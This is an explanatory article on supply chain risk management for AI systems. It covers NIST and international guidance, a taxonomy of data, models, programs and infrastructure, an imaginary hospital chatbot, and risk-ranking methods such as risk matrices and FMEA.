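# Supply chain risk management for AI and machine-learning systems

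## What supply chain risk management is, and what goes into an AI system

Supply chain risk management is the organised work of finding out what a product depends on, judging what could go wrong with each dependency, and acting on that judgement. Manufacturers developed it to cope with events such as a fire at a supplier's factory. Governments and companies now also apply it to technology, a branch that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls cybersecurity supply chain risk management (C-SCRM). An AI system's supply chain includes everyone and everything outside the user's control that contributes to the system's output, from the text used to train its model to the data centre where it runs.

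### Basic terms

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), NIST's main guidance on the subject, defines risk as a measure of how far a potential event threatens an organisation. Its size normally depends on how much harm the event would do and how likely it is. The glossary defines a supplier as anyone who enters into an agreement to provide a product or service, including resellers. That definition fits a company with a sales contract better than a volunteer who posts free code online, but AI systems contain a lot of free code.

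Suppliers have suppliers of their own, and each step away from the buyer is a tier. In one of NIST's examples, a manufacturer runs short of critical parts because ransomware has hit a supplier three tiers down. Risk managers also call the buyer's supplier a third party and that supplier's own supplier a fourth party. A third party can do damage even if it sells nothing technical. In another NIST example, a retail chain suffers a huge data breach through its air-conditioning contractor, which had access to the chain's data-sharing portal.

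Programmers similarly distinguish direct dependencies, the components a system uses, from transitive dependencies, the components that those components use. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted both in 48 open-source projects that together cover every stage of an AI system, from collecting data to serving answers. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which bring in 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many. A particular company's system may look different from this collection. If anything, the count is too low, because it omits the transitive dependencies of components written in C and C++, two of the most common languages for fast numerical code.

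Buyers can see less of their supply chain with each tier of suppliers. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) uses food makers' working solution to this problem as its template. A food manufacturer prints a batch number on each package and records the batch numbers of the ingredients that went into it. When someone finds a contaminated package, the manufacturer traces the contaminant to an ingredient and warns the supplier. The supplier looks up who else bought from the same batch, and those customers recall their own products. Products made from other batches can stay on the shelves. Each firm only has to keep good records of its own purchases and sales, so no one needs a map of the whole chain. Makers of large AI models mostly offer nothing comparable. Sheh and Geappen describe these companies' usual attitude as "trust us",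 with little or no chance for customers to trace what went into a model.

### From factories to federal computers

In March 2000 a fire struck a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque that supplied two rival mobile phone makers, Ericsson and Nokia. Nokia recovered quickly and gained market share, while Ericsson left the handset business, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Systemic Supply Chain Risk*. Norrman and Wieland (2020), in *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time*, found that by 2003 Ericsson had a dedicated supply chain risk manager and a process for identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks. But the risk culture that followed the fire slowly faded in the years after 2002, when there were few incidents to practise on. After 2003 Ericsson also added software that maps the sites of its suppliers and sub-suppliers. When the two researchers arrived for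 interviews one morning in June 2018, just after an earthquake had hit Osaka, Ericsson's staff had already checked which suppliers were in the area and concluded that they didn't need to raise the alarm.

In NIST's first report on the subject, *Notional Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Federal Information Systems*, Boyens, Paulsen and colleagues (2012) wrote that US agencies had no consistent or comprehensive way to understand how suppliers made and delivered the hardware and software the agencies bought. They offered ten practices that built on existing work in logistics, reliability, security and safety. These included giving every element and actor in the chain a unique identity and recording provenance, meaning where an item came from and who handled it. NIST published fuller guidance in 2015 as Special Publication 800-161.

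Two events then brought the subject to wide attention. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid code in routine updates of network software from the Texas company SolarWinds, and nearly 18,000 customers received one, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). In December 2021 a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free logging component inside thousands of other packages. Organisations had to rush to find out where they used it because nobody had a list, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Federal agencies were poorly prepared for either event. GAO, the government's auditor, had found in 2020 that none of 23 agencies had fully adopted the practices for reducing supply chain risk, according to its testimony to Congress, *Cybersecurity* (2021).

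NIST published its revision of the 2015 guidance in May 2022, partly in response to a presidential order on cybersecurity. The revision divides the work into four steps (frame, assess, respond, monitor). NIST also dropped the phrase "ICT supply chain" (ICT stands for information and communications technology) because cybersecurity risks arise in the supply of every kind of product.

### Four components and the roles behind them

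A hospital or law firm applying this guidance to an AI product needs to know what the product contains and whom to ask about each part. Sheh and Geappen published their taxonomy in November 2025 for such buyers, most of whom have no expertise in AI. It divides the supply chain into four components, each with its own roles.

| Component | What it covers | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples, human feedback, documents the system looks up, web pages it visits | Creators make, label or record data; hosts store it; aggregators define collections; users select and use collections |
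| Models | The learned model, with any filters and sub-models its maker supplies as part of it | Creators build and maintain models; hosts make them available; users select and combine them |
| Programs | Code that people engineered: chat applications, search software, training code | Developers write programs; integrators set them up and configure them; hosts make them available; users choose and run them |
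| Infrastructure | Hardware, networks, storage, operating systems, security systems | Developers create it; integrators set it up; hosts make it available; users run their data, models and programs on it |

One organisation can hold several roles or share a role with others. The split between aggregators and hosts matters most for very large datasets. The aggregator may publish only a list of web links, while the material stays on sites whose owners do not know it is part of a dataset.

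A user's instruction to a chatbot does not count as part of the supply chain, but a document that the user pastes in with it counts as data. Sheh and Geappen count as a "model" whatever its creator treats as one self-contained unit, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a vendor's model is a single neural network or a bundle of networks and hand-written rules. Parts that the creator expects others to change, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that an integrator gives a chatbot), fall outside the model.

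The taxonomy is coarse in places. It puts chips and cloud services under one heading, although a chip shortage and a failure at a cloud company call for different precautions. Sheh and Geappen also did not assess how well the taxonomy helps organisations in practice, leaving that to future work, so for now the case for it is that it is quick to use.

### A hospital buys a chatbot

Sheh and Geappen try out their scheme on an imaginary hospital that is negotiating a contract for a chatbot to advise its doctors. The hospital deals directly with an integrator, the firm that will configure the system. Filled in with the parts that such a product commonly has, the example looks like this:

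| Part | What it does | Who fills the roles |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Handles language in general | An AI company is the model creator |
| Medical fine-tune | Adapts the base model to medicine through further training | A medical software firm is the model creator, and a user of the base model and of medical datasets |
| Retrieval database | Supplies documents and records for the chatbot to consult before it answers | The hospital creates the patient records and a publisher the clinical guidelines; the integrator is the data user |
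| Software | Runs the chat window and passes text between the parts | A vendor and many open-source volunteers are program developers; the doctors are program users |
| Agent tools | Let the chatbot query other systems, such as admissions | The tools' makers are program developers; the hospital is the data host, unless it outsources storage |
| Hosting provider | Runs the models and returns answers over the internet | The provider is both model host and program host |
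| Cloud | Provides the computers and storage that the hosting provider rents | A cloud company is the infrastructure host; makers of chips and operating systems are infrastructure developers |

The integrator is the hospital's third party. If the integrator hires the hosting provider, the provider is a fourth party, and the cloud company is one tier below the provider. The medical fine-tune could come from almost anyone. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, held more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*.

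The hospital controls its own patient records, so strictly speaking they are outside its supply chain. Sheh and Geappen still list the hospital as a data creator, because systems of this kind often need cleaner data than people do. A clerk may know that a birth date of 1 January 1900 means "unknown", but a chatbot may treat the patient as well over a hundred. Because the hospital knows about such quirks and the integrator does not, the hospital has reason to record them and ask for tests on them.

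With the base model the positions are reversed, and the hospital may never learn what data went into it. Sheh and Geappen still advise the hospital to find out who made the model and which version it is getting, so that it can watch for public reports of problems. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, would make this easier. Many hospitals would first have to correct their lists of vendors, since the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that many healthcare organisations work from incomplete or outdated ones. AI can also arrive without a purchase. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet update that adds AI text prediction to the keyboard staff use to fill in patient records.

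### How AI components differ from ordinary software

Cesarano and Monperrus sort the contents of an AI system into symbolic and trained artefacts. Scripts, configuration files and prompt templates are symbolic because people or machines wrote out their logic explicitly, so a reader can work out what they do. A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are a trained artefact. Their effect comes from the data and from chance events during training, and nobody can infer it from inspection alone. The same is true of adapters, compressed copies and merged models. An engineer can confirm that the right weights file arrived by checking its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But a matching hash doesn't show how the model behaves or whether the training went as its maker claims.

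This advantage of code is easy to overrate, because code that anyone may read can go unread for a long time. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the feature that made Log4j vulnerable entered its public source code in 2013, and an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw eight years later. After the report, though, programmers could locate the fault, repair it and publish a corrected version for others to examine. A hospital that finds its chatbot recommending wrong doses can't locate the fault this way, because the model's weights contain no faulty line to look for.

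Data also enters while the system is running. A given version of the model doesn't change after training, but the retrieval database can change every day, and the text that the chatbot fetches from it becomes part of the model's input. Agent tools also bring in data from other systems. A test before purchase therefore covers the model together with the documents in the database at that time. If a publisher revises a guideline a month later, the chatbot's answers change even though nobody has modified the chatbot itself.

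Parts of an AI system can also depend on one another in ways that no file declares. If the medical fine-tune is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the base model, its behaviour is undefined with any version of the base model other than the one it was trained on. The retrieval database also depends on the embedding model, which turns passages of text into numbers so that software can search them by meaning. If a supplier replaces the embedding model and nobody rebuilds the database, searches still return passages, but less relevant ones.

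According to Cesarano and Monperrus, AI systems fail silently, whereas conventional software tends to show an error message or crash. They describe a system whose answers get worse over two weeks in which the search index, a safety filter and the system prompt all change. Response times and error rates look normal throughout. The staff may notice the decline only when complaints pile up, and they cannot tell which change caused it unless the operator has recorded which version of each part produced each answer. The difference from conventional software is one of degree, since the tampered SolarWinds updates caused no visible errors either. But SolarWinds involved a skilled attacker who was trying to stay hidden, while a chatbot can get worse through routine maintenance.

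The hospital's chatbot could do so by design. In Sheh and Geappen's example, it normally uses a medical model to interpret certain inputs and switches to a general model whenever the medical one is unavailable. The switch keeps the service running, which is presumably its purpose. Doctors see the same window and the same fluent prose, so they have no cue to treat the general model's answers with more caution. Sheh and Geappen suggest that the hospital require a clear notice whenever the chatbot is running without the medical model. To put that in the contract, the hospital has to learn before signing that the product contains two models.

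## The risk management cycle and who carries it out

The hospital will get that notice into its contract only if someone there is responsible for finding out what the chatbot contains and the people in charge of the purchase listen. Boyens and colleagues devote much of NIST's guidance to who these people are and what they do at each of its four steps: frame, assess, respond and monitor. An organisation may reorder the steps or run several at once, and it decides how thorough to be. People often return to one step because of what they learn at another.

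### The four steps

In the framing step, managers decide which risks the organisation cares about. They start from its goals, budget, the laws and internal policies that bind it, and the results of earlier rounds. They write down their assumptions about threats and weaknesses, how much risk they will take, and which goals take priority when they conflict. Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation will take in general, and risk tolerance is the limit it sets for a particular activity. The step produces a strategy, a policy that gives named roles their authority, and a plan for carrying out both.

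Suppose the hospital's board decides that the chatbot may be out of action for half a day, because doctors have always managed without it, but that a pharmacist must check every dose it suggests. The buyers can use those two limits to decide where to focus their effort. The board also has to set the scope of the exercise. If it covers only products the hospital buys, it misses the AI keyboard that arrived with a tablet update. Boyens and colleagues point out that organisations acquire a lot of technology outside the purchasing process, for instance by downloading open-source software or finding a new use for an old product.

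Assessment takes these limits and assumptions and applies them to actual products and suppliers. It consists of five analyses:

- Criticality: how much harm the loss or corruption of a component would do to the purpose the system serves. Boyens and colleagues added this task to the older NIST process on which they built.
- Threat: what could cause the harm. Some threats are hostile, such as a supplier's employee inserting malicious code, and others are not, such as a flood, shoddy work or new sanctions.
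- Vulnerability: the weakness that lets the threat do damage. It may lie inside the organisation, as with software that nobody has updated, or outside, as when two main suppliers rely on the same sub-supplier.
- Likelihood: the chance that the threat exploits the vulnerability within a given time. For an attacker, assessors judge capability and intent, and for other events they look at how often such things have happened.
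- Impact: the degree of harm that would follow.

The hospital's assessors would probably rate the medical fine-tune as critical and the link to the admissions system as a convenience. One non-adversarial threat to the fine-tune is that the AI company may retire the base model. The hospital is vulnerable to this if the fine-tune is an adapter that works with only one version of that model. The assessors can judge the likelihood from how long the company has kept earlier versions running, though a company that has sold models for only a few years has a short record. The impact depends on whether doctors see a notice when the chatbot falls back on its general model.

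The step ends with a statement of how exposed the organisation is, which may be a description, a ranking or a sum of money. Boyens and colleagues also set out what US agencies must record when they have to report or escalate a risk, including the exact product and version, the sources of information, the assessors' confidence in each finding, and which findings will go out of date. That last item would be useful to anyone assessing an AI product, because the supplier may replace the model within months.

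After the assessment, managers can accept each risk, avoid it, mitigate it (make it less likely or less harmful), share it with another party or transfer it to one. The hospital might accept slow answers at busy times. It could avoid one danger by not letting the chatbot place drug orders. The on-screen notice would mitigate the risk of a silent switch between models. The hospital might share the risk of the base model being retired by splitting the cost of keeping a second one ready with the integrator, and transfer some of the financial risk to an insurer. The head of the organisation remains accountable even if an insurer pays for the loss. This step produces decisions, safeguards and a list of remaining work with deadlines.

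Monitoring starts from those safeguards and the assumptions behind them. Staff watch for changes in the product and its suppliers, check that the safeguards work, and report what they find. The hospital could ask the chatbot the same clinical questions every month and after every change the integrator announces. If the integrator replaces the base model, the assessors have to look at the product again. Growing reliance on the chatbot is easier to miss. After two years, doctors may depend on it so heavily that half a day without it has become dangerous. The board then has to revise the limit it set at the start, even if the safeguards are working perfectly.

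### Three levels and their documents

Boyens and colleagues divide the work of risk management among three levels of an organisation. Each level adapts what it receives from the level above and reports back on progress.

| Level | Who acts | What they do | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Chief executive and other senior officers, including those for risk, information, security and purchasing | Set the risk appetite, allocate money and assign authority | Overall strategy, policy and high-level implementation plan |
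| Mission and business process | Managers of programmes, engineering, purchasing and supplier relations | Set tolerances for their own area and manage its suppliers | Strategies, policies and implementation plans for that area |
| Operational | System owners, developers, testers and contract staff | Choose safeguards for one system and keep them working | A supply chain risk plan for each system |

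At the hospital, the board would act at the first level, the heads of medicine and pharmacy at the second, and the team that runs the chatbot at the third. The chatbot's plan describes the system, its design, the agreements behind it, the people responsible and what they will do if it fails. The team would also follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, a separate seven-step procedure for individual systems that includes a formal decision to authorise the system before use.

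Reports from system teams to senior managers are as important as the instructions that come down. If the chatbot, the transcription software and the billing assistant all run on the same company's hosted model, each team could reasonably call an outage a nuisance in its own plan. Only someone who reads all three plans can see that one outage would stop clinical advice, note-taking and billing on the same morning. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October 2026, explains how organisations can use risk registers, which are running lists of known risks, to report system teams' findings to senior managers.

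Large organisations can set up a central office to assess suppliers for every department, so that each one doesn't have to learn how to do it. Boyens and colleagues see this as a model mainly for large, complex enterprises and acknowledge that the three levels may be less distinct in small and medium-sized businesses. In a small clinic, the same two people might write the policy, choose the vendor and deal with chatbot failures, but they still need to decide how much risk the clinic will take before they hear a vendor's sales pitch.

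### What the buyer can see and control

All three levels are within the buyer's own organisation, while most of the risk comes from outside it. The buyer has less visibility into, and control over, each further tier of suppliers, according to Boyens and colleagues. A buyer can negotiate detailed requirements with an integrator that builds or customises a system for it, but a company that sells one standard product worldwide has much less reason to change it for a single customer.

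The hospital can therefore ask the integrator for almost anything, including the right to watch tests. The AI company behind the base model probably offers the hospital the same terms as everybody else, and the hospital may have no agreement at all with the cloud company underneath. It can ask the integrator to pass requirements up the chain, but each supplier has to agree, and extra testing or documentation may raise the price. Boyens and colleagues advise buyers to weigh that cost against the risk of going without. Where requirements can't be passed on, the buyer has to rely on its own measures, such as testing the finished product or keeping a fallback ready.

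Buyers can save money by accepting evidence that a supplier already has, such as a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard on information security. This works less well for new products. If a supplier passed its audit before it made the model it's now selling, the buyer may need a fresh assessment.

### What the guidance on AI adds

The four steps apply to any technology, so they don't specify what a hospital should ask about a model. In March 2026, security agencies from eight countries tried to fill this gap with NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. Australia led the work, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined it. The guidance covers data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It describes ten risks and gives a key question for each,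 which a buyer can put to a vendor almost unchanged.

| Component | Risks | What to ask, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor or biased data; poisoned data (data that someone has altered to make the model misbehave); exposure of training data | Where does the data come from, and how do you check its quality? How do you know nobody has tampered with it? How do you limit the damage if it leaks? |
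| Models | Malicious code in a saved model file; malicious changes to the model; malware hidden in it; inputs designed to fool it | How do you verify a saved model? How do you know nobody has altered it? How do you check for hidden malware? How does it cope with unusual inputs? |
| Software | Weaknesses in libraries and tools | How do you keep dependencies from adding vulnerabilities? |
| Infrastructure and hardware | New openings for attack through AI chips, their drivers and their firmware | How do you keep these openings to a minimum? |
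| Third-party services | Poor security at a provider | How do you protect yourself from a provider's bad habits? |

Some of a vendor's answers are easier for the hospital to check than others. A good answer about saved model files is that the vendor uses a format that cannot run code, and a technician can confirm this by looking at the file. Answers about malicious changes to the model are much harder to check. NCSC New Zealand acknowledges that such changes can be hard to detect before testing, and that the effectiveness of many of the new security tools is hard to verify. A vendor's assurance that it checks for these changes is therefore weaker evidence, and the hospital should ask what the vendor tested and what it found.

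Nine of the ten risks are security risks in the usual sense. The tenth, poor or biased data, can arise without an attacker. None of the questions covers what happens if a supplier retires its model or goes offline, although the suggested contract terms include continuity requirements. A hospital that used only the ten questions could leave the retired base model out of its assessment.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, comes closer to that problem. It calls for contingency plans to handle failures in third-party data or AI systems that the organisation considers high-risk. It also covers policies on suppliers' intellectual property, an examination of every component's risks, and regular monitoring of pre-trained models. Its scope is wider than security, since a model with no security flaws can still infringe copyright. For security, it refers readers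 to other NIST documents, including the Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of results that a security programme should achieve.

In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which adapts that list to AI. It covers each of the framework's outcomes, including ten on supply chains. For seven of the ten, the advice on securing AI systems begins with the statement that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The other three are mostly about data and openness. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware, and to count both training data and the data a model receives in use as supply chain data. They also advise buyers to consider how open a supplier is about its data, training and evaluations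 before signing a contract.

So the drafters believe that the existing process mostly carries over to AI, provided that organisations extend it to data. They are specialists who consulted widely, but nobody has yet tested their judgement by comparing organisations that followed the advice with others that didn't. The phrase about standard practices also helps only organisations that already have some, such as a hospital with a mature programme, which can keep most of what it does. A hospital without one has to start with the general guidance.

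Reviewers found other parts of the draft unclear. The draft gives each entry a priority from 1 to 3, and one of the supply chain entries marked 1 says that the usual methods remain largely the same, so the number could stand for general importance or for how much AI changes the work. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), commenters asked for clearer definitions and an explanation of how NIST had set the priorities. NIST offered them four options, including a scale showing how far AI differs from traditional cybersecurity and a version with no priorities. The same session also covered what "standard cybersecurity practices apply" means.

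The profile was still unfinished in mid-November 2026. Comments had closed on 30 January, according to Megas and colleagues, and NIST had planned to release the next version, the initial public draft, during 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, lists concerns raised by participants at the January workshop, including the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms. The terms have since changed again. The project page is now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", and its status is "Reviewing Comments". NIST also uses the phrase as the heading of its general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited in September. Despite the new name, the project still covers ordinary machine learning and generative systems.

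NIST is also preparing more detailed lists of safeguards, called control overlays, planned for 2026 and early 2027, with separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. NIST explained at the April session that the method requires an organisation to have a security programme and an explicit risk tolerance already. An organisation that skipped the framing step would therefore have to complete it before using the overlays as intended.

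Buyers outside the United States are more likely to come across international standards, three of which address different aspects of AI supply chains.

| Standard | Subject | Use to the buyer of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Managing risk of any kind | Offers a general process much like NIST's: set the context, assess, treat, monitor and review. It is a guideline, so suppliers can't hold a certificate for it |
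| ISO/IEC 27036 (several parts) | Information security in dealings with suppliers | Helps with requirements for supplier agreements, with separate parts on technology supply chains and cloud services |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Management systems for organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Includes controls on how responsibilities are divided among suppliers, partners and customers. Auditors can certify an organisation against it |

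An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor examined how a company manages its AI work, but not that a particular model gives safe advice about doses. The hospital could therefore reasonably prefer a certified integrator and still insist on its own tests.

### How well organisations carry it out

GAO audited 23 US agencies for seven basic practices, such as putting an executive in charge, documenting the agency's supply chain and reviewing a supplier before signing. No agency had fully adopted all seven, and 14 had adopted none. GAO made 145 recommendations. In 2023 it checked the Defense Department, which had not been among the 23, and found four of the practices fully in place and three partly. That is a much better result, but it is weak evidence of progress elsewhere, because the department has unusually strong reasons to worry about its suppliers and far more staff to work on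 the problem.

Private companies do not seem to be ahead. In the British government's 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey of 2,180 businesses, 14% said they reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers and 7% said they did so for their wider supply chain. Most British businesses are small, and many may buy little technology that could do them serious harm. Still, the drop from 14% to 7% is consistent with businesses being able to see less of their supply chain beyond their immediate suppliers.

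These figures cover technology suppliers in general, and good numbers on AI are harder to find. NCSC New Zealand mentions a survey in which most organisations reported effects from AI-related data leaks, but it doesn't name the survey or give its sample size. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the respondents were typical or what they counted as a leak.

Audits and surveys like these record whether an organisation has adopted a practice. They do not measure whether the practice prevents harm, which is difficult to study. Boyens and colleagues note that years may pass before anyone exploits or discovers a weakness in a supply chain, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the supply chain caused an incident. If an organisation with a careful programme has had no incidents, the reason may be the programme or luck.

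This makes it easy for the process to turn into paperwork. The hospital could have a strategy, a policy, two implementation plans and a plan for the chatbot, all signed and up to date, without anyone having asked the chatbot a question about a dose. An auditor checking for documents would be satisfied. The incentives also favour paperwork, since a missing document is easy to spot, while a poor judgement about a supplier may not come to light for years.

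Boyens and colleagues write that the plans for individual systems are not "intended to be documents developed to satisfy a compliance requirement", and that organisations should be able to show how they have used them to make decisions. This is what NIST wants, and it doesn't prove that organisations behave this way. It does suggest a better test for an auditor, who could ask the hospital to name something it bought, refused or changed because of the plan. Ericsson would have passed, since its staff used their supplier records to decide what to do after the Osaka earthquake. Where such paperwork didn't exist, organisations had to search for Log4j without a list.

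Boyens and colleagues also let organisations cover supply chain matters in existing documents instead of writing separate ones. For the chatbot, a small hospital might need only a few pages that name the person in charge, the limits the board has set, the suppliers and versions involved, and the changes that require a new assessment. The person in charge would need enough time to read the integrator's notices and the authority to switch the chatbot off.

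## How supply chain risks are estimated and ranked

The person in charge of the hospital's chatbot can't investigate every supplier with equal care, so the hospital needs a way to decide which risks to deal with first. The methods range from sorting components by importance to simulating thousands of possible years. The hospital and all its figures are made up, only to show how the arithmetic works.

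### Ranking components by importance

Criticality analysis starts from a system's purpose and works back to its parts. For a hospital chatbot, assessors list what it does for doctors and note which components each task needs. For each component, they ask what would happen if it disappeared or kept running but gave wrong results, and how quickly the hospital could replace it.

Loss and corruption can have very different effects. If the cloud goes down, the chatbot stops, and doctors can manage without it for half a day. If an update corrupts the medical fine-tune, the chatbot keeps answering but gives some wrong doses. The link to the admissions system is only a convenience if it can only fail, because staff can look up the record themselves. But if it can return another patient's weight, and the chatbot uses that weight to calculate a dose, the link is critical too.

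Boyens and colleagues advise organisations to record a criticality level for each direct supplier. The level depends on how important the supplier's products are to the organisation's work and how heavily the organisation relies on that supplier. At a minimum, the organisation should then inspect its critical components for signs of tampering.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) ranks suppliers across the whole industry. It uses a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases, producing a network of about 9,700 organisations. The ranking depends on the measure. Google has the most relationships, Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps downstream of it, and the chipmaker TSMC scores highest on how far upstream a supplier is. The search began with 36 large model providers,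 so coverage is best around them. The network might not include the firm that made the hospital's medical fine-tune, although the hospital depends on that firm more directly than on most of the large companies.

### Multiplying likelihood by impact

A critical component may still be very unlikely to fail. As Gutfraind and Bier explain in *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), risk analysts usually account for this by listing the possible events, estimating how often each happens in a year (f) and how much harm it does each time (c), and adding up the products to get the total risk, R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

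NIST's Risk Exposure Framework, which Boyens and colleagues set out in an appendix, turns this into a procedure with six steps. An organisation plans the exercise, then describes its situation, including known weaknesses and how much risk it will accept. It selects a few threat events, traces the consequences of each through the departments affected, chooses safeguards, and finally checks whether they work. It records each event on a standard form. For the retirement of the base model, the hospital's form might look like this:

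| Entry | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Threat event | The AI company retires the base model, and the medical fine-tune stops working |
| Outcome | Doctors have only the general model until the software firm has made and tested a new fine-tune |
| Impact | $600,000 in staff time and rushed work |
| Likelihood | 20% a year |
| Risk exposure | $120,000 a year |
| Acceptable level | $50,000 a year |
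| Safeguard and its cost | Keep a fine-tune of a second base model ready, for $40,000 a year |
| Effect of the safeguard | Impact falls to $100,000; likelihood stays at 20% |
| Remaining exposure | $20,000 a year |

The safeguard costs $40,000 a year and reduces the expected loss by $100,000. It doesn't change the likelihood of the retirement, because the hospital has no influence over the AI company's plans. Boyens and colleagues suggest estimating a worst-case impact as well as the most likely one, which would matter here if the retirement came during a winter flu wave.

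The form is most useful for comparing safeguards. In one of NIST's examples, a company relies on a telecommunications part that its maker has discontinued, so it may buy counterfeits. Redesigning the system for a newer part would cost about $1 million. Better testing and some backup parts would cost $180,000 and reduce the yearly chance of premature failure from 25% to 8%, so the company chooses those. NIST doesn't explain where the 25% comes from.

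### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate risks with words or colours instead of numbers. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and each cell is rated low, medium or high, for example. People can fill it in quickly at a meeting, but they may use the same word for different numbers, or different words for the same number. In another NIST example, a computer maker faces a 10% yearly chance of losing $40 million in profit, and the form lists this likelihood as "moderate". After the company has planned its safeguards, the form lists the likelihood as "low", but the figure next to it is still 10%.

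*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that risk matrices can mislead even when they are carefully worded. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the hospital uses a four-cell matrix in which likelihood counts as high from 50% a year and impact from $500,000. A risk that is high on only one of the two measures gets a medium rating.

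| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Expected yearly loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches get worse after a botched update | 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| The hosting provider raises its prices sharply | 45% | $400,000 | $180,000 | Low |
| The AI company retires the base model | 20% | $600,000 | $120,000 | Medium |

The largest of the three risks has the lowest rating, so using the matrix to compare it with either of the others gives the wrong answer, which is worse than choosing at random. Cox found that this can happen when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that common events tend to be mild and severe ones rare, as with many real risks. A finer grid makes such reversals less common but can't rule them out, because two risks can always fall just on either side of a boundary between cells.

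Talbot, who writes about risk management, defends matrices. He accepts most of Cox's findings within the scope of the study, but objects that examining a poorly defined matrix without the information people put into it doesn't show how it performs in practice, just as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose doesn't show how people use the drug. This is reasonable, since people at a workshop often know things that the grid leaves out. But Talbot's argument doesn't show that matrices lead to better decisions, and Cox found little rigorous research on whether they do. Cox recommended only that people use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them.

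Cox's measure, expected loss, is also open to question. A hospital board may reasonably care more about a small chance of a patient's death than about a larger average loss of money. It should then state this preference openly, because readers can't infer it from the colours in a matrix.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, argues that mapping out possible accidents and checking the critical safeguards is a better use of time than debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. That advice suits the hospital. Its staff don't need a matrix if they have numbers to multiply. If they have only words, they can use the matrix to record what they agreed, but they shouldn't use it to decide how to spend the budget.

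### Failure mode and effects analysis

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Assessors break the system down into functions, list the ways each could fail, and look for the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure's severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to notice), usually from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number.

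| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot switches to the general model without a notice | 6 | 5 | 9 | 270 |
| An update corrupts the medical fine-tune, and some doses are wrong | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| A supplier changes the embedding model, and searches find less relevant passages | 4 | 6 | 6 | 144 |
| The cloud fails, and the chatbot stops | 5 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

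The detection score is useful for AI systems because many of their failures are silent. An on-screen notice would cut the switch's detection score from 9 to 1 and its risk priority number from 270 to 30. The cloud failure ranks last because it is obvious when it happens.

The two scores of 144 show the method's main weakness. One failure could kill a patient and the other wastes doctors' time, but both get the same total (9×2×8 and 4×6×6). Eighteen different combinations of scores come to 144. The scores being multiplied only rank failures, so a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4, and multiplying them wrongly treats them as measurements.

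*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an extension called FMECA, which adds a criticality ranking usually based on severity and probability. If the hospital multiplied those two scores, the dangerous failure would get 18 and the nuisance 24, so the nuisance would rank higher, which is worse than a tie. A simpler remedy is to deal with every failure of severity 9 or 10 first and use the product only to sort the rest.

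FMEA examines one failure at a time, so it can also miss harm caused by a combination of failures. Sheh and Geappen warn that in an AI system the risks from individual suppliers may interact in ways that are hard to predict. A slightly outdated guideline and a slightly overconfident model might each be tolerable alone but together produce firm advice to give a dose that is no longer recommended.

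### Fault trees and common causes

Fault trees were designed to show how causes combine to produce an unwanted event. An analyst starts from the event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with OR where any one is enough and AND where all must happen together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the first large-scale use of the method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

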